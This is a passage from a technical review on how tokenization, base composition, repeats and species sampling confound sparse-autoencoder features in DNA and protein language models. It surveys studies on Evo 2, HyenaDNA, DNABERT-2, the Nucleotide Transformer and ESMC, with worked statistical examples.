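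In *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, Ma (2025) applied this idea to the predictions of the Nucleotide Transformer, DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA. Ma measured how often the predicted class changed when a sequence was replaced with its reverse complement, and how closely the outputs for the two versions correlated. The models often gave inconsistent predictions even when the correct answer was the same for both strands. HyenaDNA uses single-base tokens, so token boundaries cannot be the only cause. Ma did not examine SAE features, but a changed output implies that some internal activations changed too.

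Comparing SAE features between strands requires two adjustments. In a 6-mer model, the cuts fall between the same bases on both strands only if the sequence length is a multiple of six. Running both strands at all six offsets avoids this problem but takes 12 runs. In a model that reads from left to right, a motif feature may fire only after the model has read the whole motif. It then fires at one end of the motif on the forward strand and at the other end on the reverse strand, so a shift of up to the motif's length is not a failure.

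Some biology depends on the strand. A feature for start codons, for example, should not activate when the gene runs in the opposite direction. Ma included the task of identifying a sequence's strand as a case where forcing the two predictions to agree should do harm. Many transcription factors, by contrast, can bind a site in either orientation, so a feature that detects only one orientation captures at most part of the binding rule.

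### How repeats and species shape the vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding favors frequent strings, and genomes contain many repeats. In *When Repeats Drive the Vocabulary*, Popova, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2025) trained a separate tokenizer on each of nine complete primate genomes: three human, and one each from a chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, siamang gibbon, Sumatran orangutan and Bornean orangutan. Each vocabulary had 512,000 tokens. Of all the distinct tokens, 51.2% occurred in only one vocabulary and 0.6% (11,569) occurred in all nine.

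Popova and colleagues measured the difference between two vocabularies as the share of their combined tokens found in only one of them. The three human vocabularies differed from each other by just 12.5% to 23.4%, but they mostly differed by more than 90% from those of other great apes, including chimpanzees.

Popova and colleagues attribute the differences between vocabularies to repeats found in particular species, but some of the differences may also come from the algorithm magnifying near-ties. When two pairs are almost equally common, a small difference in counts decides which one merges first, and later merges build on that choice. In their list of early merges, all nine vocabularies agree through the seventh token. The eighth is AG for the humans, chimpanzee, gibbon and Sumatran orangutan, but CA for the bonobo, gorilla and Bornean orangutan. This split separates the chimpanzee from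 the bonobo and the two orangutans from each other, although both pairs are close relatives. A two-base token is also too short to be specific to any repeat.

To find out what the shared tokens represent, Popova and colleagues matched them to annotated regions of a human genome. Repeats accounted for 77.6%, compared with about 54% of the genome. The figure was 77.3% to 77.8% for the vocabularies of DNABERT-2 and two other models, GENA-LM and GROVER. But Alu elements, which are short repeats with a very large number of copies, were underrepresented. They make up about 11% of the genome but accounted for only 0.4%.

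These percentages are hard to interpret. They barely differ between vocabularies of 610 and 32,000 tokens, which suggests that they depend partly on how the study assigned tokens to regions. Exons accounted for about 10.4%, whereas *BMFM-DNA* (Li, Dey and colleagues, 2025) puts protein-coding sequence at about 1.5% of the human genome. Short tokens also occur almost everywhere. DNABERT-2's median token has seven bases, and a given seven-base string would occur by chance about 180,000 times in three billion bases. The study supports the view that repeats influence byte-pair vocabularies, but does not show that three quarters of the tokens are specific to repeats.

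### How a long token can pass for a motif

Longer tokens match more specific sequences. DNABERT-2's vocabulary includes tokens of up to 32 bases, and GENA-LM's includes tokens of up to 64. An SAE feature for such a token fires on an exact string, as a motif detector might also be expected to do.

Suppose a 12-base token contains an 8-base binding site and occurs only in copies of one repeat. A database lists 1,000 such sites, and 600 of them lie inside this token. A feature that activates only on this token has a precision of 8/12 = 0.67, measured per base, and a recall of 0.6, measured per site. Its F1 is 0.63, which is high enough to count as a match under Simon and Zou's rule, even though the feature misses all 400 sites outside the token. Repeats can also confound motif matching in models without long tokens.

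If no database listed the site, the feature would look like a discovery. Its strongest examples would all contain the same 12 bases, which would look like strong evolutionary conservation but would only reflect that the long token matches that exact string. Changing one of the four bases outside the suspected motif tests this explanation, because it leaves the motif intact but prevents the tokenizer from using the long token. The feature should keep firing if it responds to the motif, and stop or weaken sharply if it responds to the token.

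### Token-identity features

The simplest tokenization feature fires whenever a particular token occurs, regardless of context. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* reports such features for individual bases in HyenaDNA. One peaks at cytosines throughout a 500-base stretch of chromosome 14. In ESM-2, Simon and Zou found three features for glycine, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Strengthening these features on one glycine changed the prediction only at that position, whereas strengthening features for collagen also changed predictions at later positions.

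A feature that activates on glycine responds to a real chemical property of the protein, but it repeats information already in the input. That is why such features still appeared when Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights. The feature can also fail to match any known annotation, because a database of sites and domains need not have a label that covers every glycine.

Related evidence from DNABERT concerns the whole model rather than SAE features. In *Distinguishing word identity and sequence context in DNA language models*, Sanabria, Hirsch and Poetsch (2024) found that DNABERT predicted hidden 4-mers with about 54% accuracy. Overlap with visible tokens left only one base unknown, so the model was mostly choosing among four candidates. When they trained it further to predict the next four bases, with no overlap, accuracy was only 2.4% to 3.0%, compared with 0.4% by chance. They concluded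 that DNABERT had mainly learned the identity of its tokens and little about the wider sequence.

Estimates of how much of a dictionary such features can fill come from text models. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of features in SAEs for the language model GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The two groups can overlap. They argue that the last few tokens largely determine an activation and that some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so the SAE reduces its total error most by learning those sequences first.

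Their remedy is a lookup table that stores one vector for each token and adds it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

With the table, the features no longer need to represent the current token t, which leaves more of the dictionary for context. Fewer than 5% of features then responded strongly to any single token, and the SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features.

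The GPT-2 percentages may not apply to biological models. A protein model has only 20 common tokens, so single-token features could fill a dictionary of 10,240 entries only if many were duplicates. Short combinations could fill much more of it, since there are 400 possible pairs of amino acids and 8,000 triples. Genome models with about 4,100 tokens are closer to text models in vocabulary size. The lookup table would be small in either case, with about 20 rows for a protein model and 4,107 for the Nucleotide Transformer.

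### Measuring token concentration

Token concentration is a quick way to find candidates for token-identity features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, defined it as the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. If A_i(t) is the summed strength of feature i over all occurrences of token t, then

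$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{top } 30} A_i(t)}{\sum_t A_i(t)}$$

For a protein or single-base model, the top 30 tokens would include every common token, so C would always be close to 1. Using only the top one or two tokens is more informative for these models, and researchers should compare the result with those tokens' frequencies. Leucine makes up about a tenth of residues in typical proteins, so a feature that fired at random would put about 10% of its activation on leucine.

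High concentration alone does not make a feature trivial. A feature for zinc-binding cysteines could put nearly all of its activation on cysteine, as a token-identity feature for cysteine would. The two differ in coverage, the share of all cysteines on which a feature fires. Coverage is much lower for the zinc-site feature.

Ma and colleagues selected language-model SAE features that were more active on text containing reasoning, then inserted a few of each feature's top tokens into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These percentages do not describe SAE features in general, because the features were selected for their apparent link to reasoning. The equivalent test for a protein model is to insert a cysteine into a shuffled sequence, which should activate a cysteine feature but not a zinc-site feature.

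## Base composition and repeats

A genome model that reads one base per token, and so has no token boundaries to learn, can still represent a region's GC content or whether a sequence belongs to a repeat family with thousands of copies. SAE features for these properties can agree with a list of binding sites without detecting the sites themselves.

### Scoring a motif

A transcription factor binds many short stretches of DNA that resemble one another, and the pattern they share is its motif. Most factors tolerate some variation, so databases such as JASPAR describe a motif by the probability of each base at each position. A position weight matrix turns these probabilities into scores by comparing them with the background frequencies of the bases:

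$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log_2 \frac{p_i(b_i)}{q(b_i)}$$

Here b_i is the base at position i, p_i(b_i) is its probability in the motif, and q(b_i) is its frequency in ordinary DNA.

Suppose a motif has eight positions, each with one preferred base, either G or C. The preferred base has probability 0.85, and the other three have 0.05 each. With a background of 0.25 for every base, a preferred base adds 1.77 to the score and any other base subtracts 2.32. A word with no mismatches scores 14.1, one with a single mismatch 10.0, and one with two mismatches 5.9. Words with at most one mismatch therefore pass a threshold of 10.

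### How GC content passes for a motif

GC content is the share of bases that are G or C. The human genome averages about 41%, but some regions, including many promoters (where transcription of a gene begins), exceed 60%. The average also differs between species.

If G and C are equally common, each has a probability of 0.2 in DNA with 40% GC and 0.325 in DNA with 65% GC. A given 8-base word made only of Gs and Cs then has a probability of 0.2⁸ in the first case and 0.325⁸ in the second, assuming that neighboring bases are independent. The ratio is about 49. Words with other compositions behave differently:

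| 8-base word | Copies per million bases at 40% GC | Copies per million bases at 65% GC |
|---|---|---|
| All G or C | 2.6 | 124 |
| Four G or C, four A or T | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| All A or T | 65.6 | 0.9 |

A feature may fire in GC-rich windows without detecting any motif. Among 10,000 windows of 200 bases, about 240 contain the G/C word at 65% GC, compared with about 5 at 40% GC. If the matrix accepts one mismatch, the counts are about 3,450 and 160. An enrichment test would therefore link the feature to this motif and to most other GC-rich motifs in the database. A feature for AT-rich DNA would match AT-rich motifs in the same way. For example, AGATAA, the GATA site, is about nine times as frequent at 40% GC as at 65%.

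Researchers can correct for this by comparing the windows where a feature is active with other windows of the same GC content. They can also use local base frequencies as the background for the matrix. With a 65%-GC background, the perfect word in the example scores 11.1 and every word with a mismatch scores below 8, so only the perfect word passes the same threshold.

A composition feature is much harder to mistake for a motif feature when researchers score individual bases. Even at 65% GC, words with at most one mismatch to the motif cover less than 2% of the bases, so a feature that fires throughout GC-rich DNA would have a precision below 0.02 for this motif. High per-base precision is evidence against a broad composition feature, but the feature could still be detecting a repeat.

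### How repeats multiply a motif

Low-complexity sequence uses few different bases in a simple pattern, such as a run of As or CACACACA. It repeats the same short subsequences, so a motif that resembles one of them matches many times within a small region.

Transposable elements are longer sequences that can move or copy themselves within a genome, or that descend from sequences that could. One of them, Alu, is about 300 bases long and has more than a million copies in the human genome. Mutations have made the copies differ, but many still share long stretches of sequence.

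A feature that detects part of a repeat can look like a feature for a short DNA word. A given 8-base word should occur by chance about 46,000 times on one strand of a three-billion-base genome. If 100,000 copies of a repeat also contain the word, the repeat supplies 69% of its occurrences. A feature for that part of the repeat would then have a recall of 0.69 for the word. Its precision could also be high, because it would fire at the same place in every copy. Matching for GC content would not reveal the mistake, so researchers would have to score the feature on the occurrences outside the repeat.

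### Ali's test of transcription-factor features

In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and found thousands of features that mapped to transcription-factor motifs. But GC content and repetitive elements severely confounded the simple comparison with position weight matrices, so the comparison produced hundreds of spurious "transcription-factor features."

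Ali's replacement protocol matches sequences for composition and accounts for actual binding. Composition matching removes the advantage of a feature that responds only to GC content. Binding information matters because a transcription factor occupies only some copies of its motif, and the occupied copies differ between cell types. A feature for binding should favor the occupied copies, so one that fires on every copy is detecting the motif.

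Ali then ablated individual features to see how far each model's predictions shifted. The tests covered three factors: CTCF, which helps fold DNA into loops; GATA1, which controls genes in developing blood cells; and REST, which silences neuronal genes in other tissues. In each of the six conditions (three factors in two models), 7 to 14 of the 15 tested features passed, so between 49 and 77 of the 90 tests passed overall.

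Two negative controls, one with randomly selected features and one with scrambled binding labels, gave no detectable signal. The random features show that removing an arbitrary direction does not produce the effect, and the scrambled labels show that the procedure does not find binding features when the labels carry no information.

Neither control can rule out confounding by base composition or repeats. Scrambling the labels breaks their link to binding, but also to everything that accompanies binding, such as nearby repeats. Features picked at random will rarely track composition closely, so ablating them is a weak test of whether composition explains the result. A stricter control would ablate features chosen because they follow GC content or fire on repeats, and check that this does not reproduce the reported effect.

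Ruling out confounds therefore depends on the composition matching, and how well that works depends on which properties Ali matched. Two sequences can have the same GC content but very different numbers of CG pairs, which are unusually common in many human promoters. If Ali matched only GC content, a feature that responds to CG pairs could still be mistaken for a binding feature at promoters.

The Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 receive only DNA, which is nearly identical in all of a person's cells, so a feature can track binding in one cell type only through the sequence around the site. This qualifies Ali's conclusion that the models represent cell-type-specific binding. The surrounding sequence might contain motifs for other factors active in that cell type, which would be a biological explanation, or the region might differ in base composition, which would be a confound. Still, about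 half or more of the tested features passed in nearly every condition, in two models with different tokenization. This is the best evidence so far that some transcription-factor features in genome models reflect more than composition.

### What the HyenaDNA study controlled for

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, published a year earlier, used a simpler comparison. Its SAE had 8,192 features and was trained on activations from the third layer of a HyenaDNA model that reads up to 32,000 bases. The researchers converted JASPAR binding sites to base-by-base labels for each strand and counted a feature as on wherever its activation exceeded 0.15.

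The study filtered the sites by motif frequency and by the p-value of each match. This removes weak matches, but it does not correct for composition if the p-values assume the same background for the whole genome. The researchers also shuffled activations before training the SAE so that a batch would rarely contain several from the same sequence. Shuffling helps the SAE avoid overfitting to particular regions, but it does not test what the features detect. The study describes no GC-matched comparison, exclusion of repeats, scrambled sequences or measurements of binding.

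These controls matter for all three of its named examples. Two are motifs of C2H2 zinc-finger proteins, many of which bind inside transposable elements, so a feature for a common repeat could match such a motif with high precision. The third, MA0052.5, belongs to the muscle protein MEF2A and consists mostly of As and Ts, so AT-rich or low-complexity sequence could contribute to the match.

The study reports relatively high precision and variable recall for these features. High precision makes a broad GC or AT feature an unlikely explanation, but a feature that fires on part of a repeat could produce these scores. So could a feature that fires on very few bases, especially when researchers choose the best match among 8,192 features and many motifs. Rescoring the three features outside annotated repeats would be a simple first check.

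*Hidden State Genomics* (2026) trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a Nucleotide Transformer model and found that the features' correlations with regulatory annotations were inconsistent across layers and insufficient for causal interpretation. It then compared DNA that binds cisplatin, a cancer drug, with DNA that does not, and tested candidate features by intervention. Base composition is a concern here too, because cisplatin binds mainly at neighboring guanines, so sequences that bind it should be richer in G.

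*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared Evo 2's SAE features with its raw activations on human genomic annotations. The SAE features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations. This comparison can show that an SAE separates concepts better, but it cannot rule out base composition as the explanation for a feature, because both the features and the raw activations carry information about composition.

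### A model score that follows AT content

Composition affects whole models as well as individual features. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested five genome models on promoters from the bacterium *E. coli*. These promoters have two six-base boxes, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 bases apart. Changing the second box to TGTAAT weakens the promoter. An AT-rich stretch called an UP element can compensate, but only if it lies upstream of the first box.

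Cheng and Zhang built 650 sequences of 100 bases each. The main comparison was between sequences that had a weakened box and compensating elements and sequences that had a weakened box alone. Control sequences had the same bases as the compensated ones, but their UP element was downstream of the first box, where it cannot work. If a model has learned how these promoters work, it should assign a higher probability to a compensated sequence than to its control.

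HyenaDNA scored the compensated sequence above the uncompensated one in 63% of pairs, the only result of the five that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But it scored the correctly placed UP element above the misplaced one in only 48% of pairs, about what chance would give, which weakens the case that it recognizes a regulatory element. The other four models ranged from 40% to 52% in the same comparison.

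Cheng and Zhang tested the effect of composition by keeping the motifs fixed and raising the AT content of the surrounding sequence from 30% to 80%. HyenaDNA's log-likelihood rose by 21 units. The correlation between AT content and log-likelihood was 0.78 for HyenaDNA, 0.87 for Caduceus and 0.96 for the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2. HyenaDNA's log-likelihood fell by about 3.7 units when the UP element was removed, but by only about 0.5 when it was moved to the wrong place.

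AT content explains only part of these results. Going from 30% to 80% AT changes about 44 of the 88 bases outside the two boxes, so each additional A or T raises HyenaDNA's score by roughly half a unit. The UP element adds three or four more As and Ts than a balanced background would, which accounts for slightly less than two of the 3.7 units. The element is also almost a run of As, and its low complexity may account for some of the rest. AT content also does not explain why all five models scored the weakened box above the intact one on average, since the intact box has one more A.

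A model with about 100 parameters can solve the task. It scores the boxes with position weight matrices at the expected positions and correctly ranks 98% of the pairs with misplaced elements. This is unsurprising because its designers built in the right positions, but a version given only the elements' order and spacing still reaches 92%. When Cheng and Zhang removed all positional rules, the model scored 63% on the compensation test, the same as HyenaDNA, and 56% on the placement test.

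HyenaDNA was trained only on the human genome, so its failure on bacterial promoters is weak evidence about how it handles human motifs. Evo 2 is a fairer test because its training data included many bacteria. It scored the misplaced element slightly higher on average than the correctly placed one. Cheng and Zhang also conclude that larger models have a stronger composition bias, but they base this on a few models that differ in training data and architecture as well as size.

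The test measures output probabilities, not SAE features. But if a model's output depends on AT content, its activations must carry related information, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. Such a feature would fire on real UP elements and could be mistaken for an UP-element detector unless someone checked whether it still fires when the element is moved.

### Comparing models with 6-mer counts

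GC content describes a sequence's composition with one number, but counting every k-mer gives a fuller description, with 4,096 numbers when k is six. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) tested how much five genome models add to these counts, using 57 classification datasets for tasks such as finding promoters, splice sites and transcription-factor binding.

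They averaged a model's final-layer activations over all tokens in each sequence, then trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on the 6-mer counts, the activations, or both. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

| Model | Datasets where 6-mer counts beat the model | Mean change in MCC from adding the model to 6-mer counts | Datasets improved by adding the model |
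|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer v3 | 13 of 57 | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | 26 of 57 | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | −0.034 | 18 |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 52 of 57 | −0.075 | 8 |

The models may still contain information beyond composition, despite the negative numbers. Each split in a random forest considers a random subset of the inputs, so adding 1,920 activation values from Evo 2 makes each split less likely to consider a helpful 6-mer. Averaging over tokens also hides local features, and the final layer may not be the most informative. For Evo 2, taking the maximum over tokens instead of the average raised the mean MCC from 0.245 to 0.295, still far below the score for 6-mer counts.

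The study also used linear regression to predict the activations from 6-mer counts. The median R² was 0.75 for HyenaDNA, 0.71 for Caduceus, 0.51 for Nucleotide Transformer v3, 0.19 for DNABERT-2 and 0.17 for Evo 2. Composition therefore linearly predicts most of the variation in HyenaDNA's averaged activations. It is a serious alternative explanation for HyenaDNA's SAE features, although the SAE study used another version of the model and an earlier layer.

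A low R² does not show that a model has learned biology. Evo 2 had the lowest R² and also the worst classification results. Civale and colleagues warn that the part of the activations that 6-mer counts fail to predict can contain noise, modeling artifacts, effects of sequence order, and nonlinear functions of composition. For example, a feature that turns on only when GC content exceeds 60% depends entirely on composition, but a linear regression would predict it poorly.

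### Shuffling a sequence without changing its 6-mers

To isolate the effect of order, Civale and colleagues rearranged each sequence while keeping its 6-mer counts exactly the same. With 2-mers, for example, ACAGA and AGACA both contain AC, CA, AG and GA. To find such rearrangements, an algorithm draws an arrow for each 2-mer from its first base to its second. Any path that uses every arrow once spells a sequence with the same 2-mers. For 6-mers, each arrow runs from the first five bases to the last five.

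When a linear classifier trained on the original sequences was tested on shuffled ones, mean MCC fell by 0.143 for Nucleotide Transformer v3, 0.063 for HyenaDNA and 0.024 for DNABERT-2. Some of this loss could have occurred because the classifier was trained only on unshuffled DNA. Retraining it on shuffled sequences reduced the drops to 0.079, 0.030 and 0.013. Nucleotide Transformer v3 lost performance on 53 of the 57 datasets, so some of the information it uses depends on sequence order. HyenaDNA was also sensitive to order, but adding it to 6-mer counts did not improve performance on average, so sensitivity to order alone does not make a model useful.

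These drops may understate the role of order. The algorithm can rearrange a sequence only where the same five bases occur more than once, so a short sequence may barely change. The researchers left sequences with no valid rearrangement unchanged.

The same shuffle could test SAE features, but researchers would have to choose k to suit the motif. A 6-mer-preserving shuffle keeps every copy of AGATAA, so a true GATA feature and a composition feature could both stay active. Preserving only single-base or 2-mer counts would destroy most GATA sites while keeping GC content the same. The binding motifs of CTCF and REST are about 20 bases long, so the 6-mer shuffle is more informative for them. If a supposed CTCF feature is just as active after the shuffle breaks up the motifs, it responds to shorter sequences.

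### Repeats that functional databases leave out

A feature for a transposable element reflects real sequence, as the collagen features in ESM-2 do. Biologists have cataloged most repeat families in the human genome, so such a feature should match a known annotation if the test includes repeat annotations.

*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* used TopK SAEs to find features for transcription-factor motifs, RNA-binding protein motifs, and transposable elements in the early layers of Borzoi. Unlike the other models here, Borzoi learned to predict laboratory measurements of gene activity from DNA.

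Borzoi may have learned to recognize transposable elements because some of them contain sites that regulate genes. But short sequencing reads from a repeat can match many places in the genome, and software often discards reads it cannot place, so the measured signal drops in repeats even if the cell's activity does not. A feature for a repeat could therefore help Borzoi predict real regulation, this loss of signal, or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing old copies, which have enough mutations for reads to match only one place, with young copies that are nearly identical.

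Proteins also have repeats and biased composition, such as long runs of glutamine. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents ESMC's 16,384 features as covering protein biology from sequence to three-dimensional structure and catalytic motifs. GPT-5 described 1,251 of these features (7.6%) as compositional bias or repeats, while Hu and colleagues list 269 (1.6%) under sequence motifs.

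These counts depend on how GPT-5 drew the boundaries between categories. Another 1,431 features fall under disorder, and disordered regions often have biased composition, so a feature for proline-rich disordered regions could reasonably go in either category. The counts still show that repeats and composition account for a noticeable share of the features in a protein dictionary.

Hu and colleagues also compared ESMC's features with short amino-acid words, much as Civale and colleagues did for DNA. They predicted which of 161 enzyme subclasses a microbial protein belongs to. A classifier given only which three-residue words occurred in the protein was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 78.9% for one given the protein's 64 strongest SAE features. Together, the features carry information that this classifier could not extract from short words. But BLASTp, which searches for similar proteins,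 reached 80.5%, so much of the features' advantage may come from recognizing protein families.

### Evo 2's prophage feature

Bacterial genomes contain a different kind of inserted DNA. A prophage is the genome of a virus that has integrated into a bacterium's chromosome. Bacteria also store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, in CRISPR arrays, separated by copies of a short repeat. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes SAEs that the company trained with the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2. The SAE features include some for prophages and CRISPR elements.

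The best-known Evo 2 feature, feature 19746, fires on annotated prophages in *E. coli* and also on CRISPR spacers. On the spacers, it might be responding to their viral origin or only to the highly regular repeat structure of the CRISPR array.

The feature still fired when the researchers scrambled the spacers in a CRISPR array. It also fired after the last repeat, where a spacer would normally come next. The researchers took this as evidence that Evo 2 associates spacers with phage DNA and has not simply memorized phage sequences. The result is evidence against memorization, but it also shows that the surrounding repeats are enough to make the feature fire inside an array, even without viral sequence.

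The feature also fires on prophages, which are not arrays of short repeats, so it is not a general repeat detector. Two further edits would show what it responds to in a CRISPR array. The first would keep the natural spacers but replace each repeat with a different random sequence, to test whether the viral DNA in the spacers can activate the feature alone. The second would replace every repeat with the same unrelated sequence, to test whether any regular array is sufficient or the repeat must look like CRISPR.

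*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing et al., 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It marked prophages clearly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or was active elsewhere, so the clear examples in *E. coli* overstate its reliability. With its activity smoothed and filtered, it reached an average MCC of 0.636, which is surprisingly good for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680, and geNomad, a specialized detection tool, scored about 0.11 higher than the classifier.

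Some of the feature's activity outside annotated prophages may come from other mobile DNA. The feature also fires on unannotated regions that contain genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that insert or flip DNA. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two models had flagged as phage, and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. They conclude that most of the 305 are real mobile elements that resemble prophages in composition and structure. A feature that fires on such regions might represent mobile DNA in general.

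Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether GC content alone could explain how classifiers built on genome models tell phage DNA from bacterial DNA. Shuffling each sequence while preserving its GC content reduced the MCC to between 0 and 0.13. They tested the classifiers, not feature 19746, and the result does not rule out a contribution from richer measures of composition. Their results with an untrained model suggest that such measures matter. A classifier using activations from a Nucleotide Transformer with random weights reached an MCC of 0.583, compared with 0.951 for the trained model. Random weights preserve information about which 6-mers a sequence contains, so 6-mer composition could account for much of the 0.583.

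## Species composition and database contamination

Base composition differs between species as well as between regions of one genome, so a feature that follows composition may also mark a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants). If most sequences with some function come from one clade, a feature that marks the clade will seem to detect the function. Contamination causes a related error when DNA from another organism or a laboratory tool gets into a genome record, because a model can then learn sequences that the listed species does not have.

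### Uneven sampling of the tree of life

Public protein databases grew without a plan for covering evolutionary diversity, as the research company Arcadia Science (2024) points out. The review *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* lists model organisms, pathogens, human-related sequences and protein families that are easy to assay as over-represented. UniProt has twice as many sequences from bacteria as from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei), according to *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models*.

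Raw genome counts also overstate diversity. The training data for the Nucleotide Transformer models include more than 3,200 human genomes and genomes from 850 species, according to *Large language models for biological sequence analysis in infectious disease research*. Two people's genomes differ at roughly one base in a thousand, so the human genomes are nearly identical.

Researchers who built statistical models of single protein families met this problem long before foundation models. Their methods assumed that sequences were independent samples, but related species have had little time to diverge, and laboratories often sequence many strains of one species. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) warns that the resulting clusters of similar sequences create spurious correlations unrelated to function. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012)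 corrects for this by giving each sequence a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of sequences that closely resemble it, including itself. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sequences are near-copies from strains of one bacterium, and the other 100 resemble no others in the set. The 900 together then count as one sequence, and their share of the total weight falls from 90% to about 1%.

The same weights are useful for SAE features. If a feature's 20 strongest examples come from 20 strains of one species, every position will look perfectly conserved, even though they amount to a single observation. Removing near-duplicates before ranking the examples shows how many independent sequences activate the feature.

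### How a sequence reveals its species

Most amino acids have several codons, and species differ in which ones they use. Suppose one species uses the codon CTG for half of its leucines and another for only a tenth, and a gene has 30 leucines, 15 of which use CTG. Its leucine codons are then (0.5/0.1)¹⁵ × (0.5/0.9)¹⁵, or about 4.5 million, times as probable under the first species' codon frequencies as under the second's. One gene is therefore enough to tell these two species apart, and a model that can do so will predict the next codon better.

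Some clades even assign different meanings to the same codon. Most organisms end a protein at TAA, TAG or TGA, but mycoplasmas use only the first two and some ciliates use only TGA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues inserted premature stop codons into genes and found that Evo 2's predictions followed each group's code. For ciliates, this required 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding sequence. A feature that carried this information would identify a clade but also reflect real biology, so it would mislead only a researcher who interpreted it as something else.

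Protein models are not given codons, but amino-acid composition also varies between clades, and related species inherit the same residue at positions where several would work equally well. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* compared model embeddings with evolutionary distances in 114 datasets from the protein-family database Pfam. The models captured broad relationships better than fine ones, and fewer than 10% of neurons broadly reproduced the distances. An SAE could therefore pick up ancestry from the embeddings, at least at the level of large groups.

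### When a clade feature passes for a function

In this invented example, a feature fires on 80% of proteins from clade A and 5% of proteins from clade B, whatever the protein does. The function being studied is common in clade A and rare in clade B. Each table cell gives the number of proteins on which the feature fires.

| | Clade A | Clade B | Both clades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the function | 320 of 400 (80%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |
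| Lacks the function | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Within each clade, the feature is equally common with and without the function. In the combined column, however, it appears to detect the function, with a precision of 325/425 = 0.76, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.70, well above Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5. Requiring a match in two halves of the data, as Simon and Zou did, does not catch this error if both halves contain the same clades.

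With many clades, researchers can combine the within-clade comparisons into one number, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

For clade k, a and b are the numbers of proteins that have the function, with the feature on and off respectively, c and d are the same counts for proteins that lack the function, and n is the total number of proteins. An odds ratio of 1 means no association between the feature and the function. In the example, the ordinary odds ratio for the combined data is 7.4, and the Mantel–Haenszel ratio is exactly 1.

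The choice of clade matters because species are not independent observations. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein made this point about comparative studies in 1985, and Arcadia Science describes biological foundation models as scaled-up versions of those studies. Two traits can occur together in a hundred species because one ancestor had both. This can happen inside clade A too, if all its proteins with the function belong to one genus. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison at several levels, such as phylum, family and genus.

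A stricter test is to choose the feature and its threshold using some clades, then score it on whole clades that were held out. A feature that detects one of the original clades will fail on the held-out clades, while a feature that detects the function should still work. Failure does not rule out a feature for the function, because a held-out clade may carry out that function with unrelated proteins. Success does not show that the foundation model can generalize to new clades, because its training data probably included the held-out ones.

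Neither test works if every sequence with the function comes from one clade and every sequence in that clade has it, so researchers then have to edit sequences. For a genome model, they can rewrite a gene with another species' preferred codons, which leaves the protein unchanged. A feature for the protein's function should still activate on the rewritten gene, whereas one for codon use should activate less or not at all. The surrounding DNA still reveals the original species, so researchers also need to test the rewritten gene within the other species' genome sequence. For a protein model, they could replace surface residues with ones common in another clade, but this may alter the protein's function.

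### Species bias in protein model likelihoods

Much of the concern about species bias in protein models goes back to Ding and Steinhardt (2024). *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reported that models give systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, regardless of the protein. According to Valence Labs' summary of the work, species identity explained 26% to 69% of the variance in likelihood after controlling for the type of protein, depending on the model.

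Ding and Steinhardt traced the bias largely to unequal numbers of sequences per species. A species also benefits from data on its relatives, so Ding and Steinhardt estimated an effective count for each species. They weighted the sequences of every other species by how much they expected the two species' versions of a protein to overlap. If mutations occur at a fixed rate, the overlap decays roughly exponentially with time, which gives a count of the form

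$$\tilde{n}_i = \sum_j n_j\, e^{-\alpha\, d(i,j)}$$

Here n_j is the number of sequences from species j, d(i,j) is the time since species i and j last shared an ancestor, and α sets how quickly the overlap decays with that time. If a species has 100 sequences and a relative has 10,000 at an overlap of 0.5, the species has an effective count of 100 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,100. A species with 1,000 sequences and no close relatives has an effective count of only 1,000.

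The bias can harm protein design. A designer who changes a protein to raise the likelihood a model assigns it also makes it more like proteins from well-sampled species. If the starting protein comes from a hot-spring microbe, this can remove the adaptations that keep it stable in heat.

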